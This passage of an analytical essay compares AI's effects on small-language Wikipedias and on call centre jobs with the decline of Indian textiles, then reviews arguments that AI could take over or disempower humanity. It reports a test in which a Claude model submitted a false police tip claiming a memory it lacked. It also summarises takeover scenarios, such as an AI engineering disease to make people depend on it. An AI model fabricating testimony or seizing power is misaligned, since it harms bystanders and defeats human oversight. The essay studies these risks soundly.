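The editors decided against banning the association. Under the new rule, a translator who receives four warnings within six months for text that its sources don't support will be blocked after another such error. Editors may then delete that translator's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it. The association's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, accepted that errors occur but said that people review the translations. The association has added a check by a second language model, which Zimmermann said would not replace human review.

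The editors could enforce such a rule because enough of them could read the articles, look up the sources and argue about what to do, whereas the Greenlandic edition had only one person to do this work.

### Tools that speakers control

A language doesn't need many speakers to have a working Wikipedia. Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador, has far fewer speakers than Greenlandic, but it had a Wikipedia edition by early 2026. According to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026), a collective spent several years holding workshops where people created new words and learned to edit. A new edition must have a core group of volunteers before it can leave the Incubator, which helps guard against another case like Greenlandic. The editors still have few sources in Nawat to cite.

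AI software has also extracted about 720 million words from more than 12,000 scanned Yiddish books, and Katz and colleagues used this text to train their model. Researchers have built a basic speech recogniser for Yiddish too, and such recognisers could be especially useful for languages that people speak every day but seldom write.

*SMOL* takes a slower approach, providing professional translations for 115 under-represented languages. In *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*, Baker (2026) reports that Inuit developers in Canada continue to build Inuktitut language technology and argue that their communities should own it to guard against malicious uses of AI.

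Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* reports that mainstream devices and software do not support more than 6,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages. Without that support, their speakers can hardly write enough online to train a model, let alone correct its mistakes.

### Harm to texts and harm to speakers

The evidence shows harm to texts in languages with few speakers. Nonsense filled much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, and machine translations make up a large part of a standard Yiddish training set. There is also fairly good evidence that models write impoverished Yiddish, though the cause is less certain.

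Machine-translated pages could plausibly harm speakers. A learner might memorise invented words, or a young speaker might conclude that the language is no use online, but nobody appears to have measured either effect. The Language Committee itself wrote of a "risk of harm" to Greenlandic. Researchers could test the effect on learners by having some study machine-translated pages and others study pages by fluent writers, then asking speakers to judge the learners' writing without knowing which group it came from.

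The harm was unintended, since nobody's plan depended on bad Greenlandic or Yiddish. People who published pages they could not read ignored a foreseeable risk, because they knew they could not check the text. AI developers had clear warnings by February 2025, when *SMOL* (2025) cautioned that better translation tools could fill the web with AI text in these languages and cause problems for future training data. A developer who read that and still trained on unfiltered pages accepted the risk, but companies publish too little about their training data for outsiders to know which ones did.

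## Indian textile workers then and call centre workers now

AI can also replace work that companies in rich countries outsource to poorer ones, such as answering customers' calls. Indian textile workers faced a similar threat in the nineteenth century, when British factories began making yarn and cloth far more cheaply than anyone could by hand. In both cases, businesses on another continent adopted a technology to make or save money, and much of the risk fell on people who had no part in the decision.

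### How India lost its cloth trade

In the early eighteenth century India was one of the world's main exporters of cotton cloth. According to *Globalization and the Great Divergence* (Williamson, 2008), only Indian spinners could make cotton yarn strong enough for the warp, the threads that run lengthwise on a loom. European weavers had to mix cotton with linen. Later in the century, British inventors built machines that spun strong cotton yarn, and the price of cotton cloth fell around the world.

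In 1800, India's net textile exports still equalled 6 to 7 percent of its home market. By 1833 India was a net importer, and foreign goods supplied 5 percent of the market. By 1877 they supplied 58 to 65 percent. Hai (2022) cites estimates by the economic historian Tirthankar Roy that South Asia's handloom cloth output fell by about half over roughly a century, from 1,270 million square yards to 646 million. More than half of that fall came in the later part of the period.

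The decline displaced millions of people, many of whom moved into farming, as Hai describes. Nobody has an exact number, partly because a large share of textile workers were part-time. Hand spinners, for example, were mostly women who worked at home between other tasks. *Indian deindustrialization revisited* (Nagar, 2026) estimates the number by calculating how many people it would have taken to process the cotton and yarn that India used.

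### Machines, Mughal decline and tariffs

Clingingsmith and Williamson (2008), in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India*, place the greatest decline between about 1750 and 1860. That period begins before British factories were producing much, so they looked for causes within India as well.

The Mughal Empire, which had ruled most of India, broke up into smaller states in the eighteenth century. Williamson argues that war, insecurity and heavier rents then reduced harvests, and that droughts became more frequent. Grain prices rose, and because many workers lived close to subsistence, employers had to pay them more. What mattered to a cloth producer was the money wage $w$ compared with the price of cloth $p$. Suppose that expensive grain raised wages by 25 percent and foreign competition cut the price of cloth by 20 percent:

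$$\frac{1.25\,w}{0.80\,p} \approx 1.56\,\frac{w}{p}$$

Labour would then cost the producer 56 percent more relative to what the cloth sold for.

Williamson's main evidence is the price of India's exports relative to the price of its imports. If cheap British goods were the main cause, this ratio should have risen sharply. Between 1800 and 1870 it rose by only 15 percent in India, compared with 231 percent in Southeast Asia and 270 percent in the Middle East. Yet India lost about as much of its textile market to imports as the Ottoman Empire did. Williamson concludes that local problems mattered much more in India than elsewhere.

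The argument is weaker for the eighteenth century. India's share of world manufacturing fell from 24.5 percent in 1750 to 19.7 percent in 1800, but a country can lose share simply because others grow faster. The wage records are also limited, as Williamson acknowledges. Roy (2011), in *Consumption of Cotton Cloth in India, 1795-1940*, had not seen enough evidence to judge the climate argument, and considers mechanical inventions the most important cause of the decline.

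Indian nationalists blamed British rule for the industry's decline, and trade policy did favour Britain. Between 1701 and 1722 Parliament shut Indian cloth out of the English market. By the test used for the siege, it intended Indian merchants to lose those sales, because the ban could protect English producers only by keeping Indian cloth out. Later, when British cloth was cheaper, colonial India had free trade until the 1920s. Mexico, which could set its own tariffs, lost 15 percentage points of its textile market to imports, compared with about 68 in India. But Williamson attributes Mexico's better result to a weaker export boom, which drew fewer workers out of manufacturing. The Ottoman Empire was not a colony and still lost about 73 points, although treaties with European powers limited its tariffs too.

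A tariff would also have done less for hand spinners than for Indian factory owners. Nagar (2024), in *Essays in the Economic History of India*, used an economic model to separate the effects of trade and technology on textile employment, and found that technology was the main cause of the job losses. A spinning mill in Bombay could put a hand spinner out of work as easily as one in Lancashire. With protection, India might have had more of the new factory jobs and profits, but the factories would have employed far fewer people than hand spinning had.

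### Why weavers lasted longer than spinners

Cheap machine yarn took away the spinners' income but reduced the weavers' costs. In this invented example, a piece of cloth first sells for 10 coins.

| Situation | Price of the cloth | Cost of the yarn | Left for the weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-spun yarn | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Machine-spun yarn | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Machine-spun yarn, with competition from machine-woven cloth | 5 | 2 | 3 |

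In the second row, the weaver earns as much as before even though the cloth is 30 percent cheaper. This protection was limited because, as the third row shows, once machines also wove the cloth, its price could fall further without a matching fall in the weaver's costs.

Roy reports that regional histories show handloom weaving was quite resilient in the nineteenth century. They also suggest that hand spinning began to decline only in the 1870s, when railways reached further inland. That is much later than Clingingsmith and Williamson's dates, but the two accounts are partly compatible, because India could lose its customers abroad decades before cheap yarn reached remote villages. Handloom weavers kept a roughly stable share of the Indian cloth market from the 1890s to the 1930s.

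Many individual weavers still had to give up the trade. According to NCERT's *The Age of Industrialisation*, an Indian school textbook, Britain bought so much Indian cotton during the American Civil War that weavers could hardly afford it. The textbook quotes an 1872 census report on weavers in central India who had left in great numbers to work as day labourers.

People who bought cloth did better. Roy (2012) finds that Indians on average used more cotton cloth even as India made less of it. Some of these buyers belonged to the same families as the displaced spinners, though a spinner with no income gained little from cheaper cloth.

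### How automation abroad reaches a call centre

A company that wants cheaper customer service often hires a contractor in another country. If the company later installs a chatbot, it can reduce the contract or let it expire. The company keeps the savings, while the contractor's staff lose their jobs. Their government had no say in the decision and may have little money to help them.

The Philippines is especially exposed. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that the industry employs nearly 2 million people and brings in more than 8 percent of GDP. About 70 percent of the work comes from North America. One person interviewed in The Star's *Lacking job security, Filipino call centre workers face AI threat* (2024) said that the industry has no unions and that employers summarily dismiss workers a client no longer wants.

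AI could make call centres much cheaper to run. The forum post *where will call center workers go* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human agent and pennies with AI. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that TP, one of the largest call centre companies, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The head of TaskUs, another contractor, has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent.

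But AI can also work like cheap yarn, by making human agents more productive. A study cited in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) found that support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour, with the biggest gains among the least experienced. Contractors could then offer lower prices and win more work. Whether jobs survive depends on how much more. If each agent becomes more productive by a share $g$, and software handles a share $a$ of requests alone, the number of requests has to be this many times larger to keep employment constant:

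$$\frac{1+g}{1-a}$$

| How the company uses AI | Extra requests needed to keep every job |
|---|---|
| AI helps agents resolve 15 percent more | 15% |
| AI also handles 10 percent of requests alone | 28% |
| AI also handles 30 percent of requests alone | 64% |

A lower price could plausibly bring in 15 percent more work, but 64 percent is much harder to imagine, since most people call customer service only when something has gone wrong. Individual countries could still gain work from elsewhere. Fortune cites research finding that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that AI may now be having a similar effect, because companies can hire abroad more easily when language is less of a barrier.

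### The employment figures for 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3 percent below its peak in December 2023. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight showed employment lower than a year earlier, and the most recent showed the steepest fall.

By contrast, The Straits Times reports that the Philippine industry association counted about 60,000 new jobs in contact centres and business process firms in 2025. That brought the total to 1.68 million, up about 3.7 percent.

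Both reports can be right, because one country can gain jobs while the world loses them. The Philippine count also includes back-office work as well as calls, and covers one calendar year rather than the whole period since 2023. The industry association that published it has an interest in good news, though nothing suggests that the count is wrong.

AI could have contributed to both results. Suppose a company has 100 agents in the United States and 100 in Manila, and software starts doing a quarter of the work, so the company needs only 150 agents. It cuts 50 American jobs, because those cost more, and later moves another 20 to Manila. Its total employment has fallen by 25 percent, but its employment in Manila has risen by 20 percent. This would fit Revelio Labs' finding that the decline started in high-income countries. It would also mean that part of the Philippines' gain came from a shift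 that can't continue once the more expensive jobs are gone.

But relocation can't explain everything, because Revelio Labs also finds that total call centre employment in middle-income countries has stalled or declined since ChatGPT appeared.

### How much of the change AI explains

The best evidence that AI has affected call centre jobs comes from comparing them with other office and administrative jobs in those middle-income countries. Before ChatGPT, employment in the two groups rose and fell together. Afterwards, the other office and administrative jobs continued to grow while call centre jobs did not. A general economic slowdown would probably have affected both. But something else specific to call centres, such as customers moving to apps and websites, could have produced the same pattern.

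The timing of the slowdown in job growth in rich countries suggests that it may also have had other causes. *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* (이, 2026), an article on the Korean site Newsway, reports that Goldman Sachs found slower job growth since the second half of 2022 in industries more exposed to AI, including call centres. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and companies needed time to adopt it, so AI can hardly explain the beginning of the slowdown.

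The Straits Times cites a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab that found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment. That same month, the International Labour Organization (ILO) also concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited. These reviews could easily miss losses in one small industry, so they don't contradict Revelio Labs.

The industry in the Philippines has grown, but AI may still have reduced the number of jobs there, since growth might have been faster without it. The association has lowered its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. The old target would have required growth of about 9.6 percent a year, more than twice the rate in 2025, so it may simply have been too ambitious. American proposals to discourage companies from using foreign call centres could also make clients hesitate, whatever they think of chatbots.

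AI is therefore probably one reason for the worldwide decline, but nobody has shown how much of the decline it caused. Researchers could learn more by comparing call centre teams in the same city whose clients adopted chatbots at different times. If employment fell mainly in teams whose clients had just adopted chatbots, that would be much stronger evidence of AI's effect than a national employment total.

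### India, Kenya and Jamaica

Evidence from other countries is mostly about which jobs are at risk. Moneycontrol Hindi's *कॉल सेंटर वर्कर्स की जगह ले रहा AI* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft, Uber and other large companies are using more AI in customer service, and that India and the Philippines could suffer most. This does not show how many Indian workers have lost jobs as a result.

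Kenya and several other African countries have promoted outsourcing to provide jobs for young people. Militzer (2026), in *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector*, writes that AI is challenging earlier ideas about how to create such jobs. In a country that is still building its industry, the main loss could be jobs that are never created, which would not appear in any count of layoffs.

According to Sharma (2026) in *QA*, Jamaica is trying to win back 10,000 outsourcing jobs, and its industry association brought back its founding president in July 2026 to help. That is a heavy loss for a small country, but the number alone doesn't show that AI caused it, since contracts can also move to a cheaper competitor.

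### Where the workers go next

Revelio Labs tracked which jobs former call centre workers in middle-income countries took next. Only 10.8 percent of those who moved went into technical support, customer success (helping clients get the most from a product), or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. These figures cover only people who found other work, so they probably understate the damage.

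Call centres also matter as a first step into office work. According to an ILO working paper cited by Revelio Labs, few jobs in lower-income countries are highly exposed to automation, but many of those are entry-level office jobs that have helped women and young people into stable employment. National employment could stay strong even as these entry-level jobs disappear.

Job losses in call centres are harder to offset than those in Indian textiles were. Cheaper cloth benefited buyers all over India, but most of the savings from cheaper customer service go to foreign companies and their customers. A Filipino family that loses a call centre salary gains very little when an American bank spends less on its helpline.

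In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that some kinds of jobs would be "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as the main example, according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. He was less definite a year later, but a company that now replaces its contractor's staff with AI can't claim that the effect was unforeseeable. The company intends to end their work, because its plan requires paying fewer people. It doesn't need them to be poor afterwards, since the plan would succeed equally well if they all found better jobs. The company foresees and accepts their hardship, so it matters more what it gives up to reduce that hardship, for example by providing notice, severance pay or retraining.

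### The Next Great Divergence

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) compares AI's possible effects on whole countries with those of the Industrial Revolution. Economic historians use "Great Divergence" for the period when Western Europe became much richer than Asia. Many poorer countries have been catching up for much of the past fifty years, but UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could reverse some of that progress unless governments act.

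UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (principal author Michael Muthukrishna, according to LSE's *New report from UNDP*, 2025) argues that countries enter the AI era from very unequal positions. In some high-income economies, two in three people already use AI tools, compared with about 5 percent in many low-income countries. UNDP also says nearly 70 percent of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries. Both figures can be true because "developing" includes China and India, which have huge numbers of users and are much better prepared than the poorest countries.

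Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, says richer countries can use AI to raise productivity sooner and can better afford to help the people it displaces. In a presentation, Schellekens (2025) lists call centres among the exposed jobs and the Philippines among the countries that lack the public money to cushion the losses. Jobs held by women are nearly twice as exposed to AI as those held by men.

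The decline of Indian textiles is weaker evidence than it seems that losing an industry makes a country poor. Roy points out that textiles employed too few Indians for job losses there to affect average living standards much. Nagar argues that although India got modern industry earlier than the rest of Asia, incomes stagnated mainly because farming did not become more productive. If they are right, the loss of hand spinning ruined many families but did not by itself make India poor. Similarly, the Philippines could grow richer despite losing many call centre jobs, or fall behind for other reasons even if it kept them all.

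### How AI could help poorer countries catch up

AI may be most useful where trained people are scarce. A clinic without a specialist gains more from diagnostic software than a hospital with several. UNDP reports that digital tools give about 39 million farmers in Viet Nam up-to-date information, and that new forecasting systems in northeast India have doubled the accuracy of flood predictions. UNDP also estimates that AI could add about 2 percentage points a year to economic growth in Asia and the Pacific, although Schellekens acknowledges huge uncertainty about the size of such effects.

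These examples show that useful systems exist in poorer countries, but not that those countries are catching up with richer ones, which have the same tools and more. Schellekens cites research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that new technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in how much people use them has widened. AI could follow the same pattern, especially now that cheap smartphones are becoming scarce in Africa.

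The Straits Times recommends that the Philippines move into more specialised services, such as financial analysis, healthcare administration and supervising automated systems. Indian weavers who bought machine yarn made a similar adjustment, but they could keep using their existing skills. A call centre agent who wants to become a financial analyst needs training, and chatbots are taking over the simple tasks on which new employees used to learn. The Straits Times therefore argues for paid apprenticeships and for judging training by whether people get jobs, keep them and earn more. Revelio Labs' finding that only about one in ten movers reached a better-paid field suggests that few will manage the change without such help.

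## Whether AI could harm humanity as a whole in the same way

In all the cases so far, one group of people had power over another. Some researchers argue that humanity as a whole could become the weaker party, with AI systems and the businesses that run on them as the stronger one. Their two main arguments don't require an AI that hates people. In the first, a fast-growing machine economy uses up the land or energy that people need to stay alive, or makes the climate unlivable. In the second, institutions stop depending on people and gradually stop serving them. Both are predictions, so there are no death records or trade statistics to check them against.

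### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

A minor incident in 2026 shows how AI can affect a bystander by accident. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about a real unsolved killing and had a police form for witnesses. The model filled in the form, claiming to remember "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

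The tip ended up in spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

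A false tip does harm indirectly, by wasting detectives' time or directing suspicion at an innocent person. Anthropic's test didn't require a false tip, so the risk was unintended. It was also foreseeable, since many web pages have forms and people read the submissions.

The incident proves very little about larger harms. It involved one message, which went to spam, and Anthropic could stop the testing at any time, whereas the larger arguments are about harms that people can no longer stop. At most, the false tip is a real example of instructions missing an obvious case and a developer taking more than two months to notice the result.

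### A 2023 list of risks that nobody intends

In *TASRA* (2023), the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classify large-scale risks from AI by who is responsible for them, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were acting together and whether they meant to do it. The last column below compares their six types with the four levels of knowledge.

| Type of risk | Example | Closest level of knowledge |
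|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular is responsible | Trading programs from many companies crash the stock market | Varies from company to company |
| The effect is bigger than expected | Hate speech generated to test a filter leaks onto the internet | Foreseeable but ignored, or not foreseeable |
| The effect is worse than expected | An email assistant gradually makes its users distrust one another | Foreseeable but ignored, or not foreseeable |
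| The developer doesn't care | A company keeps a profitable system after its staff raise concerns | Foreseen and accepted |
| Criminals or states use AI as a weapon (two types) | Someone makes a delivery drone carry explosives | Intended |

The Philadelphia tip resembles the leaked hate speech on a tiny scale, because in both cases something produced during a test reached the public.

In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and took more than $1 trillion off the value of US shares within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. *TASRA* also tells a fictional story in which people can't reverse the damage. Companies automate their management and then almost everything else, because those that keep human staff can't compete. Automated firms in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one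 another, until they can keep going without selling anything to people. By the time it becomes clear that these firms are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend on them for basic needs and can't easily shut them down.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar ending, in which covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that doesn't harm machines also gets worse, and most people starve. The story counts as unintentional because nobody sets out to kill humanity, but the machines do kill violent protesters "as pests".

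People often ask how AI could kill everyone. These stories show how such a disaster could happen without anyone planning it, though they aren't evidence that it will.

### Extinction as a by-product

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction as a by-product in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think today's training methods would give a very capable AI goals quite different from human ones. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, so an AI that could overpower people would have a reason to take the resources they depend on. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on their website, describes the most likely outcome as an AI that "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people, "we tend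 to die as a side effect".

The book illustrates this with the story of a fictional AI called Sable, summarised in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*. Sable creates a virus that causes cancer, so that people will depend on AI for treatment. Later it builds so many fusion power plants that the Earth becomes too hot for people, though not for factories. By the test used for the siege, Sable intends the cancers, because its plan relies on people being ill, but the deaths from heat are a by-product.

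A rough calculation shows how much industry it would take to heat the planet this way. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space, at an average temperature of about 255 kelvin. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of that temperature, so 10 degrees of warming would require about 17 percent more heat:

$$\left(\frac{265}{255}\right)^4 \approx 1.17$$

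That is about 20,000 terawatts, or a thousand times what people use now. (Melting ice and extra water vapour would add to the warming, so somewhat less might be enough.) Reaching that level would take more than 230 years if energy use grew by 3 percent a year, or ten years if it doubled every year. The scenario therefore depends on machines building more machines, with growth far faster than any economy has ever achieved.

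Nolan (2025), in *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How*, applies the argument to present-day data centres. Meta is building one in Louisiana that will use 2.3 gigawatts, twice as much as New Orleans uses on its hottest days, and the local utility is building three gas plants to supply it. The data centre's heat is negligible on a global scale, since 2.3 gigawatts is about 0.01 percent of the energy people use. The carbon dioxide from the gas plants matters more, but it is an ordinary externality that governments already know how to tax or limit.

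### How many people might die, and why

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if AIs that defied their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of all living people would die on average, with about a 25 percent chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, but they are useful because they separate the causes of death.

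| Cause | Estimated deaths | Chance of extinction | Intended, by the test used for the siege? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% of people on average | 15% | No |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if industry hasn't caused extinction | 5% | Yes, where killing people helps the AIs gain or keep power |
| A wish to kill people or alter them drastically | An 8% chance of many deaths | 4% | Yes |

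The rows overlap, so they don't add up exactly. Greenblatt combines them by assuming that everyone dies in a quarter of cases and that about 35 percent of people die in the rest:

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

Industrial expansion is the largest cause, but his estimate for it is much lower than Yudkowsky and Soares would give, because he thinks keeping people alive would cost the AIs almost nothing. It would probably delay their expansion by less than a month, and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. Even a very slight preference for human survival could therefore be enough. He puts the chance of such a preference at 85 percent, either because the AIs care a little themselves or because others would reward them for sparing people. He then allows a 20 percent chance that it wouldn't be enough, for example because AIs were racing one another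 to expand:

$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$$

The AIs would therefore spare most people from industrial expansion about two-thirds of the time. Some smaller adjustments raise this to about three-quarters. The result depends heavily on the 85 percent figure. A commenter on the post put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Using 15 percent instead of 85 lowers the result from 68 to 12 percent.

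History gives some reason to doubt that a stronger group will avoid harming a weaker one just because doing so would be easy. Checking everyone on board the Talune would have taken about an hour, and nobody did it. Greenblatt similarly writes that human organisations "basically never do a good job" at very small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work, though he thinks AIs might do better.

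Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees with Greenblatt for another reason. Levin expects people to fight back if they see industry destroying the conditions they need to live. Either they win early and relatively few die, or the AI exterminates them to remove the threat. Levin therefore thinks an outcome in which about half of humanity dies is unlikely, and expects about 89 percent of people to die on average if a takeover succeeds. Settlers in Australia similarly became more willing to kill once Aboriginal people resisted. If Levin is right, harm that began as a side effect would probably become deliberate.

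A takeover is also deliberate, even if the deaths that follow are not. The by-product argument therefore usually depends on an AI taking power from people against their will, though not on it hating them. Lawfare points out that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't settled how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones could defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The company Mechanize, in an essay discussed in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, makes the stronger objection that their arguments "aren't rooted in evidence".

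That is a little overstated, since there is plenty of historical evidence that powerful groups destroy what others need to live while pursuing something else. But this evidence comes from cases where one side already had overwhelming power, so it doesn't show whether AI will ever have such power.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to take it. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work, which gives even a selfish ruler or employer some reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, this reason disappears, and people's deliberate influence may weaken too.

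**The economy.** Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, so people do most of the work and buy most of the output. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. If AI could do nearly every kind of mental work, workers might have no other tasks to move to, and without wages they would have much less influence over what the economy produces. In one simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not be a reliable sign of safety.

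In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs. The first can turn into the second because some things, such as land, are in limited supply. In a hypothetical example, people's income grows by 2 percent a year, spending by automated firms grows by 30 percent, and both spend the same fraction of their money on land. Because land goes to whoever pays most, people get less of it each year even though their income is growing.

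| Year | People's income | Spending by automated firms | Share of land that people can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 122 | 69 | 64% |
| 20 | 149 | 950 | 14% |

After 20 years, people have almost 50 percent more money but can afford only about a seventh as much land, including the land that grows their food. Data centre operators are already outbidding phone buyers for memory chips in a similar way. Unlike the supply of chips, which can grow as chipmakers build more factories, the supply of farmland can't grow much. A government that still had a reason to do so could stop people from being priced out by reserving land for food.

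**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroys its believers tends to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could remove this limit on how harmful an idea can be. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered later models' training data, and even other companies' models can now easily slip into behaving like it. Faulty machine translations can get into training data in much the same way.

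People might produce more art than ever and still lose influence over culture as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today, who have new tools for making and sharing their work but remain marginal in the countries where they live.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers and police. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken that check, while taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil revenue, which often have less reason to listen to their citizens.

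The oil example supports the argument but also suggests a limit. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before the oil arrived. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments still seek their votes. Political rights can therefore survive without economic usefulness, at least for part of the population. It is much less certain that they could survive if almost nobody were economically useful, because Norway still depends on its workers, and pensioners live among people who work.

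### How each loss makes the others worse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy government may not be able to correct a failing economy, or voters a failing government, because influence works in both directions. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same with much more money, and the resulting laws could make them richer still.

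Remedies for one harm can also cause another by giving governments more power over citizens. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People who have lost their jobs would depend on those payments to buy food, but the government would no longer need their taxes. If it later cut the payments, they couldn't threaten to stop working. Similarly, a state that controls AI content to protect its culture gains more power over what citizens hear about the state itself.

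This harm would not require a conspiracy, because it would come from the combined effect of decisions that each make sense for whoever makes them. A company automates to keep up with its competitors, and a country does so to keep up with its rivals. Their reasoning is similar to that of a bison hunter who gains nothing by sparing a pregnant cow because another hunter would kill it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring humans' loss of influence as it happens, for instance by tracking how many major business decisions AI systems make. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. They expect most limits on AI to be temporary, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. A country that limits AI on its own may also fall behind countries that don't. They write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for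 stopping the process.

They make a convincing case that people's usefulness protects them and that this protection could weaken. The claim that its loss would be permanent and could lead to extinction is much more speculative, because it requires AI to replace people in nearly everything and governments everywhere to fail to respond while they still can.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (August 2026) argues that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the opposition that major new technologies usually provoke. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Future conflicts could divide "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry,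 from people who have lost their work or their independence to it.

Jedlička also doubts that AI would spread evenly enough to disempower everyone. The European Union has stronger worker protection than the United States, and China's government tightly controls its companies. Early decisions can also set countries on different paths for a long time, as happened when Britain chose a standard railway gauge in 1846. Some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may resent systems that tell them what to do.

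Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of powerful AI change society so much that they redirect the technology before it arrives. The prediction that AI will make people powerless could therefore defeat itself, because people may prevent that outcome if enough of them believe it is coming. Merton lists self-defeating predictions among the sources of unexpected results.

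*Gradual Disempowerment* already gives a partial answer. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt and argue that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it became a threat. They also argue that cautious countries might lose power to less cautious ones, which weakens the argument from national differences. Jedlička's criticism that they treat conflict too briefly is fair.

The historical examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breaking often had only a brief direct effect, that suppressing a revolt can strengthen those in power, and that the gradual scenario could hold for a long time before unrest interrupts it. Timing probably matters most. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so resistance is likely to be most effective before AI can replace the people resisting. Jedlička's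 critique makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but a struggle could still end in the same result.

### The colonial analogy as a story of conquest

Writers on AI often compare its possible effects to colonisation, though many mean deliberate conquest. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, published by AI Impacts, looks at how small European forces defeated much larger societies. Cortés took the Mexica emperor hostage, absorbed a Spanish force sent to arrest him and allied with the Tlaxcalans. An AI could similarly start with few resources and use divisions among people to gain more.

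*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, adds many examples, including the Norman conquest of England. It attributes Cortés's victory to alliances, timing and terror, but leaves out the smallpox that killed the Mexica ruler and many of his soldiers. This omission makes superior strategy look more decisive than it was. The essay's example of the East India Company is closer to gradual disempowerment, because the company began as a trading firm and came to collect taxes and run an army in much of India.

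Some other writers reject the analogy altogether, saying that AI doesn't seek land or resources and does nothing until a person gives it an instruction. They prefer to compare it to antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which people created by using a powerful tool carelessly. This comparison is better in one respect, since people are creating AI too. But the companies that run AI already need enormous amounts of electricity and memory, regardless of whether the software seeks resources, and a person's instruction can be as open-ended as the one that led to the Philadelphia tip.

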